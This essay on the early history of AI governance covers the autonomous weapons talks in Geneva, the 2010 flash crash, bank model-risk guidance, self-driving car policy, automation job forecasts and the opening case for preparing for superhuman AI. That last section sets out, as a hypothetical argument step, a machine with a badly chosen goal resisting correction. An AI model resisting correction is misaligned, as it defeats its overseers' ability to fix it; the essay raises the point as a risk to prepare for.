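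The Czech delegation gave an answer that was more difficult for the campaigners, arguing that autonomous weapons would reduce deaths and accidental damage if they outperformed people. In that case, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and some of those killed might well have preferred that a machine decide. Heyns had written that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, while a machine built to meet only the legal minimum would not. He had also warned that states whose own soldiers face no danger may fight more often, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

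The second of these points was a prediction, and it applies almost as well to remotely piloted drones, whose crews are just as safe. Heyns knew of this difficulty and replied that autonomous weapons take the problem to its extreme, but that is a difference of degree. The rest of the moral case is a principle about human responsibility, which no weapons test could confirm or refute. That may be why few governments tried to rebut it and many preferred to say that they, too, wanted people in control.

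### What Heyns asked for

Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on the development, production and use of these weapons. Heyns asked only that the Human Rights Council call on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. His list does not include research, and he noted elsewhere that the value of free scientific study discourages regulation of research.

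He also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations, ethics and other fields. Within a year, the panel would take stock of the technology, judge whether existing law was adequate and propose a framework. He said states should disclose how they review new weapons, including the measures they use to test robots, and developers should write codes of conduct. Anyone who wanted to deploy such a weapon would have to show that the particular use should be allowed.

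Heyns wanted the pause at once because a technology is hard to regulate both before and after it is developed. Beforehand, little is known about its risks, so good rules are hard to write. Afterwards, the people who have invested in it may be strong enough to block them. He added that armies had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance. A moratorium suits this problem better than a permanent ban, since states can lift it if the fears prove wrong. Governments had heard part of this request in 2010, when his predecessor asked for an expert group.

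### The House of Commons debate

States discussed the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Nia Griffith, a Labour MP, raised the matter in the House of Commons on 17 June, in a half-hour debate that began after 10 p.m. According to Hansard (2013), the official record, three backbenchers spoke: Griffith, her Labour colleague Paul Flynn, and the Liberal Democrat Tessa Munt. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, replied for the government.

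Griffith asked whether Britain accepted Heyns's recommendations, and why it had been the only state in Geneva to oppose a moratorium. Burt disputed her account of Geneva. Many states had expressed no view, he said, and he thought French and American attitudes were very similar to Britain's. He then made several commitments:

- Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and the Ministry of Defence did not fund research into them.
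- The operation of British weapons would always be under human control.
- The government would join international talks, preferably under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.
- It would place its policy on the legal review of new weapons in the House of Commons Library.

He refused to turn the policy into a national moratorium and reserved the right to develop and use the technology as it evolved, within international law.

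Burt argued mainly that no new law was needed. Griffith had said that robots might never meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Burt went further, saying that they would not and that existing law should therefore already prevent anyone from developing them. When Munt asked what would stop a British company from building such weapons for export, Burt gave much the same answer and added that the weapons would not meet the export criteria.

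Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, called this inconsistent because Britain could easily turn so firm a policy into a formal moratorium. The criticism is fair. If these weapons could never be lawful, a moratorium would not deprive Britain of any lawful technology. The group's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* describes a later letter from Burt that again kept the option open. The government could have argued more modestly that nobody knows what machines will be able to do, that each weapon should be judged individually under the law, and that a general ban might rule out something that protects people. But a minister who argues this can't also promise that the law will prevent the weapons.

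A question from Flynn showed that the promise of human control was weaker than it sounded. A peer with long naval experience had described a weapon already in use that ran entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Flynn asked how it differed from a fully autonomous one. Burt said that setting the parameters was the human element, and that lethal autonomous robotics would go a step beyond anything that existed. But he had just accepted the same definition as the Pentagon's, and a ship's automatic missile defence fits it. If setting parameters beforehand counts as human control, the government could keep its promise and still deploy much of what Griffith feared.

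Britain's confidence in existing law also rested on legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. This leaves the judgment to the government that wants the weapon, as the Pentagon's directive did. No outside body checks the result, and Heyns acknowledged that states have no duty to publish it.

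### Geneva, May 2014

In November 2013, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. More than 80 governments attended, and Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, a French ambassador, chaired it. The fullest accounts are *Report on Activities*, by Wareham (2014), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and *Humanitarian arms control*, by Boulanin and Grip, a chapter of a yearbook by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

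| Position in May 2014 | States |
|---|---|
| Called for a ban | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See, Pakistan |
| Proposed a moratorium on testing and development | Austria |
| Opposed that moratorium or called it premature | France, Spain |
| Spoke of the weapons as desirable | Czech Republic, Israel |
| Did not comment on the moratorium | Israel, United States |

France objected that a moratorium would hamper civilian research because the same technology has civilian and military uses. Spain wanted states to define the moratorium's scope first. Arkin, the best-known scientific defender of the weapons, debated the roboticist Noel Sharkey before the delegates. He thought a ban premature but, like Heyns, supported a moratorium, which he wanted to last until states had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian gains were achievable.

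It is harder to say which states thought existing law was enough. Matthew Waxman, a law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration and spoke at the meeting, told the Arms Control Association that "many states" considered it a robust framework, but he did not name them. Britain had taken that view in the Commons. Everyone in Geneva agreed that humanitarian law applied to these weapons, but they disagreed on whether it ruled them out. That November, Israel said it wanted lawyers to examine the systems case by case.

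Definitions mattered at least as much as law. France thought it too early to define autonomous weapons, but it excluded automated and remotely controlled systems already in use. It associated autonomy with an absence of human supervision, unpredictable actions, and an ability to adapt, probably through artificial intelligence that learns by itself. Sweden replied that machines lie on a continuum with no obvious threshold. Under the French description, or the British military's, a government could renounce autonomous weapons and keep every weapon it already had. The Pentagon's definition covered guns that already protected ships, so a government that used it would have to exempt them.

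### Meaningful human control

Article 36 (2013) offered a way around this difficulty in a paper published that April. The group started from the British government's statement to Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. It proposed a positive duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Governments would then have to specify what a person must do in each attack, rather than agree on when a machine becomes autonomous. Any weapon that left too little for the person to do would be unlawful.

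The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Wareham reported that most of the states that spoke in May 2014, including Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, stressed such control over targeting and attacks. As a campaigner she had an interest in finding agreement, but the chairman also noted in his report that many delegations found the idea useful, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. The United States kept to the "appropriate" levels of human judgment in its own directive.

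The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed partly because nobody had fixed its meaning. It was a better subject for negotiation than autonomy, but states still had to agree on what it required. The campaigners' proposal was demanding because it called for control over "individual attacks", which would exclude an officer who sets parameters and then lets a weapon fight for hours. Burt's idea of control would allow that. Heyns had pointed out that a person who can override a machine may have no real chance to do so if it acts in nanoseconds on information the person cannot see, and he counted such weapons as autonomous in practice. By the same reasoning, a fast missile defence system would also count as autonomous, though few delegates wanted to prohibit one.

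### The second meeting and the researchers' letter

Most delegations that spoke at the treaty's annual meeting in November 2014 wanted to discuss the subject further. The Netherlands asked for more work on meaningful human control. The United States also saw value in continuing (*U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2014). Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic" but did not block it.

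The states agreed to meet again for up to five days from 13 to 17 April 2015. Their instructions, which Reaching Critical Will reproduced, were again to "discuss the questions", and the chair would again report under his or her own responsibility. Nobody at the meeting had authority to negotiate a ban. Boulanin and Grip had already judged a substantive agreement in 2015 unlikely.

At a scientific conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute released *Autonomous Weapons*, an open letter signed by more than a thousand researchers in AI and robotics. The institute, a non-profit, had organised a broader open letter on AI research that January. The signatories included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also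 signed.

The signatories thought autonomous weapons could be feasible within years, not decades. They argued that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and thought terrorists and dictators would sooner or later buy them on the black market. The signatories feared the weapons would be used to assassinate people, control populations and kill members of a chosen ethnic group. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

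This argument holds even if the machines make no mistakes. A weapon that identified its victims perfectly would be more useful for killing an ethnic group, so better testing would not answer the researchers' fear, and evidence of high accuracy would strengthen it. Because the letter opposed only "offensive" weapons, its ban would not cover the ship's gun that had caused Burt such trouble, though states would have to agree on what counts as offence. The letter's weak point is enforcement. If the weapons are cheap and rely on civilian technology, a government can build them in secret, and a ban may restrain only those that already intended to comply. The researchers could reply that a ban would at least stop large arms companies from mass-producing the weapons, and that a black market would get most of its supply from that production.

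When the treaty's members next met, later in 2015, they agreed to continue the informal talks with a third week in April 2016, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). This time, the experts would be allowed to agree on recommendations by consensus.

### Why weapons got a forum

Autonomous weapons were the only AI risk to gain a standing international forum in these years. A suitable one already existed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet every year and can add protocols to it. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had deployed them, which gave campaigners a precedent for acting early.

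They also organised well. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, led by nine organisations, began in London on 23 April 2013, according to its *Consensus*. It sent 40 people to Geneva the following year. Diplomats only had to imagine somewhat more autonomous versions of weapons their governments had already bought, so the campaign did not have to persuade them that machines would one day outthink people. Heyns had said that strong artificial intelligence was "not currently in the picture".

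Governments that opposed a ban also risked little by agreeing to talks. The convention works by consensus, so any one government could have stopped the talks from starting, but any one could also block a treaty later. Britain, France and the United States had all preferred this forum to the Human Rights Council. Moving the discussion to the convention narrowed the subject, because Heyns had also worried about police forces using such machines against demonstrators, and a treaty on weapons of war is poorly suited to dealing with that. Sierra Leone suggested a joint disarmament and human rights forum for this reason.

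Campaigners had another route in the treaty on cluster munitions, which Griffith cited as a model. Norway had led a group of willing states in negotiating it, and 107 of them adopted it in 2008. But by the end of 2014 none of the main producers and users of cluster munitions had joined, and combatants had used the weapons that year in Syria, Ukraine and South Sudan. A ban on autonomous weapons made the same way might have come sooner, but without the countries most able to build them. The Geneva forum included those countries but gave each of them a veto. Its expert group of 2020 and 2021 still could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

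## Civil regulators: markets, vehicles, data and jobs

Diplomats in Geneva were arguing about one class of machine. Civil uses of AI had no comparable forum, and few officials wanted one. Financial regulators dealt with trading programs, a road safety agency with self-driving cars, civil rights agencies with automated decisions about people, and labour ministries with lost jobs. This division reflected the view that AI poses many separate risks, and that the body already overseeing an activity should handle the risk AI brings to it.

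Leaving these risks to existing regulators has strong advantages. A faulty trading program can make a share price collapse in seconds, a faulty car can run somebody over, and a faulty hiring program can reject qualified people because of where they live. Preventing each of these takes different knowledge, tests and legal powers, and an existing regulator usually has some of all three. It also has a reason to consider the harm caused by delay. An agency responsible for reducing deaths in ordinary cars has to consider how many people will die if it keeps a safer car off the road, while an agency set up to control AI might not.

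Before 2016, officials rarely argued for the sector approach in general terms, so the evidence of it comes from what regulators did. The White House set out the approach in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which advised policymakers to ask first whether existing rules already covered a risk.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The full report is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame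 algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of its summary.

The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad news about European government debt had made traders nervous all day. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares that it already owned. It gave the job to a program that looked only at how much trading was going on. If $V_{t-1}$ is the number of contracts that changed hands in the previous minute, the program aimed to sell

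$$n_t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

contracts in the next, whatever the price and however short the time.

The flaw is that volume does not measure how many people want to buy and keep a contract. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts to fast traders, who then resell them to one another five times. Those resales add 4,500 to the volume, so the program raises its next target by 405, even though no new buyer wants to keep the contracts.

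High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought about 3,300 contracts net. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000, over a third of the total volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half the market's volume, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. By then, standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program finished its sale in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same company, which used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours to get through its first 75,000 contracts.

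Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety mechanism halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to rise. But the automated systems of many share-trading firms had already paused, as designed, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms then withdrew from the market. In certain shares the only offers left were "stub quotes", prices very far from the market that dealers post to meet a formal duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, though more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes had sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

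CME Group (2010), the exchange that ran the E-Mini market, objected to the emphasis on a single seller. It pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because a program told to sell 9% of the volume will sell about that share whether the market is calm or collapsing, and much of the volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly. The regulators' own numbers support CME's objection better. Up to 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all investors selling for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 net, so more than half of that selling came from others. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, likewise found "no one culprit". In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing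 large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The joint report had not mentioned him. The feedback between the programs is well documented, but how much of the fall each seller caused is less certain.

None of the programs involved needed to learn or to be intelligent in any meaningful sense, and as far as the investigators found, each did what its designers intended. The selling program followed its rule, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the share-trading systems stopped when prices looked wrong. The harm came from the programs acting in combination, so a regulator who had tested each one alone, however thoroughly, would probably have passed them all.

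The response to the crash makes a strong case for the sector approach. The regulators had the legal power to look at individual firms' trades, and they reconstructed the afternoon second by second. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker that would stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In September it extended the scheme to about a thousand companies. A market-wide breaker already existed, but the fall was too small to trigger it. The full report contained no specific proposals for preventing another crash, which surprised some on Wall Street, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An advisory committee made 14 proposals the following February, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

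A pause in trading works whatever caused the fall, so the regulators did not have to understand every program before they acted. It also works because a market, unlike a car on a motorway, can stop for five minutes without much harm to anyone.

### Model risk in banks

Eleven months after the crash, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued much more general guidance on using models. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A program that estimates a borrower's chance of repaying is a model under this definition, whether a statistician wrote its formula or a neural network learned it from past loans.

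"Model risk" was the potential for harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". This included harm from accurate models, which can do damage if a bank applies them to a new product or keeps using them after customers have changed their habits. The supervisors added that risk grows with complexity, uncertainty about the inputs, wider use and larger stakes. Banks were to consider the risk from each model and from all their models together, since several may share an assumption and fail at the same time.

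The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text attached to the letter, says these critics need an incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence in the bank for managers to act. The people who check a model should generally not be those who built it or use it. According to the guidance, users can't check a model alone because they rarely question results that favour them and may take good profits as proof of a good model.

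For a lending model, the check would have three parts. Reviewers would first examine the design, the evidence for it and the data, including whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. They would then monitor the model in use and look at how often loan officers overrule it, because frequent overruling suggests a problem with the model. Finally, they would compare its predictions with what borrowers did over a period that the developers had not used to build it. The bank should reject a model whose faults are too serious to repair. If there was too little data to test the model properly, the bank should tell senior managers and limit its use.

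This was the most complete official method of the period for controlling a system that learns from data, though it did not mention AI. It also dealt with uncertainty better than the Pentagon's directive, under which testers were to find every new state a weapon could enter. Bank supervisors assumed that every model has errors and asked whether the bank knew where they were.

The guidance had legal and institutional limits. It was written almost entirely with "should", and the reviewers worked for the bank. It covered how models interacted inside one bank, but the crash had come from programs belonging to many firms, and the mutual fund company that set off the selling was not a bank. The definition also excludes some later kinds of AI, such as a program that drafts letters to customers, because it requires a quantitative output rather than text.

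On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, which had set out the best general method of any sector regulator in 2011. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The text still applies to other AI models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

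### Cars that drive themselves

In 2011, Nevada became the first American state to authorise self-driving cars. The bill passed the Assembly by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1 (Nevada Legislature, 2011). Unusually for the time, the statute named AI, defining it as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.020*, 2011). The bill described an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself. While the bill was still in committee, Stanford CIS (2011), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, welcomed the state's initiative but questioned the bill's definitions.

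Nevada's 2011 definition of AI is too broad and is irrelevant to safety. A pocket calculator meets it by mimicking a human being doing sums, and a car could be very safe while driving in a way no person would. The rest of the law protected people by requiring the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules on safety, insurance and testing, and to confine tests to particular areas (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2013). The department also had to create a special endorsement on the driver's licence, according to Stinnesbeck, who worked for the legislature's research division. None of these requirements depended on what counts as intelligence. The chapter's list of definitions in Nevada Revised Statutes (2025) no longer includes the 2011 section on AI.

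In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers. Several states had asked the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how to allow testing of automated vehicles safely. NHTSA replied on 30 May 2013 (Crowell & Moring, *Recent Developments in Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2013). Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* sorted cars into five levels of automation.

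| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings at most | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed, as in cruise control, but does not combine the two | Drives, with some help |
| 2 | Handles at least two main controls together, such as speed and lane position | Watches the road and takes over at short notice, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions and asks for help when they end | May stop watching, but takes over when asked, with time to do so |
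| 4 | Drives the whole trip, with or without anyone aboard | Gives a destination |

Ten months earlier the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by levels. The NHTSA scale works better than the military ones because it covers a single task and is based on who is watching the road, which an inspector can ask about. It also shows where the danger lies. At level 2 the driver's hands and feet are idle, but the driver must still notice every hazard. At level 3 the driver may look away, but must then take over in a situation the car could not handle. Bradshaw and colleagues described the same weakness in human supervision that year.

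NHTSA knew it did not have the answer. It planned to study how drivers behave over long periods of automation and how a car should best hand back control. The first phase would take two years. Work on the reliability and cyber security of the electronics would take three to four years, and parallel work on performance requirements for the cars would take four. The programme had no separate budget.

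In the meantime, NHTSA advised states to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing. It strongly recommended that a licensed driver sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. It said firms should show that a car had already covered a certain distance without incident, test it only in conditions it could handle, and report crashes, near misses and failures in which the system prompted the driver to take over. The cars should also record sensor data in a crash, including whether the software was in control. These measures are sensible for a test programme and close to what Heyns had asked armies to do with weapons.

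The agency was less convincing about technical standards. It considered federal regulation of the cars' performance premature, since level 4 cars did not exist and level 3 designs kept changing. It also advised states against writing safety standards, although Nevada's law required its motor vehicle department to set minimum standards for these vehicles. If every state had followed the advice, nobody in government would have set a standard for how well a self-driving car must drive, and safety would have depended on the test driver.

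That was probably good enough for prototypes with professional drivers, and the agency had a respectable reason to wait. It had studied electronic stability control, a level 1 system that helps a driver control a skidding car, before making it compulsory on new light vehicles from the 2011 model year. A standard written before anyone knew which designs worked might have made a bad one compulsory. But the policy was suitable only while the cars were still being tested. NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) promised guidance within six months on the safe operation of fully autonomous vehicles. In 2013 the agency had known of no such system in development for wide use, but its second round of policy came before the four-year research phase was due to end.

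### Decisions about people

Governments began examining automated decisions through their work on privacy. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, President Obama asked his adviser John Podesta to review the effects of large data sets on government, business and private life. On 1 May, Podesta's group published *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, published *Big Data and Privacy: A Technological Perspective*.

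Podesta's group had expected to write about privacy but ended up writing about discrimination too. It warned that analysis of large data sets could undermine long-standing civil rights protections in housing, credit, employment, health and education. American law already barred landlords and employers from refusing people because of their race. A program that relies on something correlated with race, such as a postcode, can do much the same thing even if nobody intends it and the data doesn't include race.

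One of the group's examples was Street Bump, a Boston phone app that used the phone's motion sensor to detect potholes as people drove. Poorer and older residents were less likely to own smartphones, so a city that relied on the data alone would have sent its repair crews to richer districts. Boston noticed this and first gave the app to its road inspectors, who drive in every part of the city. The example is mild, but the same problem can arise whenever a program accurately counts data that leaves some people out.

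The scientific advisers, who looked at what technology made feasible, thought it hopeless to rely on notice and consent, which means asking people to accept a privacy policy before a company collects their data. Almost nobody reads such policies, and data that looks harmless when one company collects it can reveal something private when another combines it with other records. They therefore advised policymakers to focus less on the collection of data and more on its use. This is another form of the sector approach, because different laws govern how lenders and hospitals use data.

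Podesta's group recommended that the existing civil rights and consumer protection agencies acquire more technical expertise so that they could recognise discriminatory results and pursue them under the law. This was a fair diagnosis, since the statutes covered many of the harms and the agencies lacked people who could examine a program. But enforcement in this field often starts with a complaint, and hiring more engineers would not inform people that a program had rejected them, which they would need to know before they could complain.

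Under the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, people had a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule applied across sectors, to banks and employers alike. A company could largely avoid it by having an employee sign off on the program's answer, a problem similar to the one in the military debate over meaningful human control. Even so, the rule shows that a government could regulate automated decisions as a class without first defining AI.

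### The 47% estimate

No official body had the power to approve or forbid the loss of jobs to machines, so governments mostly needed a forecast of those losses. They got one in September 2013 from Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. Their paper *The Future of Employment* estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

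Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in an American government database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the group was confident computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if the group was confident it could not. They then picked nine features from the database to represent things machines did badly. These covered fine handling of objects and work in cramped spaces, originality and knowledge of the arts, and social skills such as persuasion, negotiation and caring for others.

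A machine-learning classifier then learned how the nine features related to the 70 labels and gave every occupation a probability between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called anything above 0.7 high risk and anything below 0.3 low risk. They found that 47% of workers were in high-risk occupations, 19% in the middle group and 33% in low-risk ones.

Because of the cut-off, the 47% includes everyone in an occupation scoring 0.71 and nobody in one scoring 0.69. The labels matter more, because they recorded experts' opinions about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by hiding some of the 70 labels and checking whether it could reproduce them. It did so well, which is evidence that the nine features captured the experts' opinions, but not that those opinions were right. Frey and Osborne also stated that they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear, because that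 depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance as well as on technology. Newspapers often left out this qualification.

The German labour ministry asked what the Oxford result meant for Germany. Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn of the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim answered in April 2015. When they applied the Oxford probabilities directly to German occupations, they found 42% of jobs at high risk of automation. They then estimated the risk for each worker separately, using an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. This allowed for differences within an occupation, since one bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures and another talking to clients. With the same cut-off of 70%, this method put only 12% of German jobs and 9% of American jobs at high risk.

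Most people have taken ZEW's estimate as a correction of the Oxford one, and it does correct one point. Occupations are bundles of tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them often changes the job rather than eliminating it. But ZEW's figure is not independent of Oxford's. The researchers estimated how workers' tasks related to the Oxford probabilities, so they kept the Oxford experts' judgements. This kind of statistical estimate also tends to pull individual results towards the average, which by itself lowers a count of those above a high threshold. The gap between 47% and 9% for the same country partly reflects how tasks make up jobs and partly shows how sensitive such totals are to method.

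Each government used the numbers to support the policy it already favoured. The German ministry opened a consultation called Work 4.0 that same month, and the lower figure supported its message that work would change more than it would disappear and that training was the right response. In Washington, the president's economic advisers used the Oxford probabilities in their annual report of February 2016 to compare workers by pay. The median probability of automation was 83% for jobs paying less than $20 an hour and 4% for those paying over $40. In December the White House put the share of jobs at risk at 9 to 47% and recommended education, help for displaced workers and a stronger safety net. Choosing policies that suit both 9% and 47% may be wise, but it also means that the forecast had very little effect on the choice.

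Thirteen years later, the first decade of "a decade or two" has passed. American payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to more than 155 million ten years later, so nothing like a 47% loss occurred. This does not refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines might be able to do. Their ranking of occupations is a better test, and its accuracy has been mixed. They gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though most taxis still have drivers. They gave writers and application software developers about 4% each, because they treated originality as a barrier. AI programs now write prose and working software, and people in these occupations are among the first to use them heavily. The experts of 2013 misjudged which human abilities would be hardest to copy, and no cut-off or task survey could have corrected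 that error.

### Robots as a single subject

The main attempt to consider all these machines together was RoboLaw, a research project that the European Union funded from 2012 to 2014. Legal scholars at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa led it, working with engineers and philosophers from several countries. They examined how robotics challenged European law and whether robots needed rules of their own. The project was smaller than the official strategies to promote robotics, and its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2014) were not binding.

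The researchers examined self-driving cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots, and found that they had too little in common for one body of law. A prosthesis becomes part of its owner and raises questions about the body and about enhancing healthy people. A surgeon operates a surgical robot, so training and the division of blame between surgeon and manufacturer matter most. For self-driving cars, the researchers worried that strict liability might discourage manufacturers from selling a product that would save lives. They recommended working case by case under common principles such as human dignity and a fair distribution of liability.

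Scholars who had looked for a general law of robots ended up arguing for the sector approach. Their conclusion is better evidence for it than the habits of regulators who had never considered anything else. But it doesn't settle the question, because the scholars had chosen their four cases by use, and machines with different jobs will naturally look like different problems. A project that studied one learning method in a car, a bank and a hospital might have noticed what the cases shared.

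The sector approach is weakest when many industries share a method. If banks, carmakers and employers all adopt the same kind of neural network, a flaw in it affects them all, but each regulator sees only its own sector and may mistake the flaw for a local fault. Under SR 11-7, banks were to add up the risk across their models, but no agency did the same for the economy. In the 2010 crash, the risk spread only from futures to shares, and a joint committee of two regulators could deal with it. A machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work would affect every sector at once. It might also do harm before any firm had sold it for a particular use, while it was still in a laboratory that no sector regulator inspected.

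Defenders of the approach could fairly argue that a general regulator in 2013 would have had no such machine to test, no agreed measure of danger and no rule to enforce, and might have spent its time restricting useful products. That is a good argument against a general licensing system in those years, but a weaker one against assigning a few officials to monitor the method itself. Doing so would have cost very little, but none of these regulators had any reason to do it.

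## The case that governments should prepare for superhuman AI

Regulators of cars and banks could watch a product in use and change their rules if they had got them wrong. A few philosophers, computer scientists and technology investors thought this would fail with superhuman AI, because people might not recover from the first serious mistake. In 2014 and early 2015 they made their case in a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, an open letter from AI researchers, and a pair of blog posts calling for regulation. The argument has five steps:

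1. People can, in principle, build superhuman AI.
2. They could do so within decades.
3. A machine with a badly chosen goal would resist attempts to correct it.
4. The harm could be permanent, up to and including human extinction.
5. Preparation takes a long time, so governments should begin before such a machine exists.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a review by Brundage (2015), Bostrom describes how people might create a superintelligence, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and then discusses strategies for avoiding it. "Default" means what happens if nobody takes special care. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, concludes more cautiously that catastrophe is "a plausible default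 outcome" if machine intelligence suddenly surges. The cautious version is enough to support the case for preparing, because governments prepare for many disasters that will probably never happen.

### Possible, and soon enough to matter

Most advocates took for granted the first step, that a machine could match human intelligence. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and helped to found OpenAI later in 2015, argued for it in the first of his blog posts that year, *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. He pointed out that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet produce very different abilities. Human intelligence might therefore come from a few methods running on a lot of computing power, which engineers could copy. He admitted that nobody understood it well enough to know: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." His explanation of intelligence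 is speculation, but the first step is hard to deny, because the brain is a physical object that does intellectual work, and an opponent would have to explain why no other physical object could.

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the research agenda that accompanied the open letter, gave no date for superhuman AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued only that few people would say with great confidence that the chance of building it in the foreseeable future was negligible. They noted that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. They wrote that a non-negligible chance of success was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

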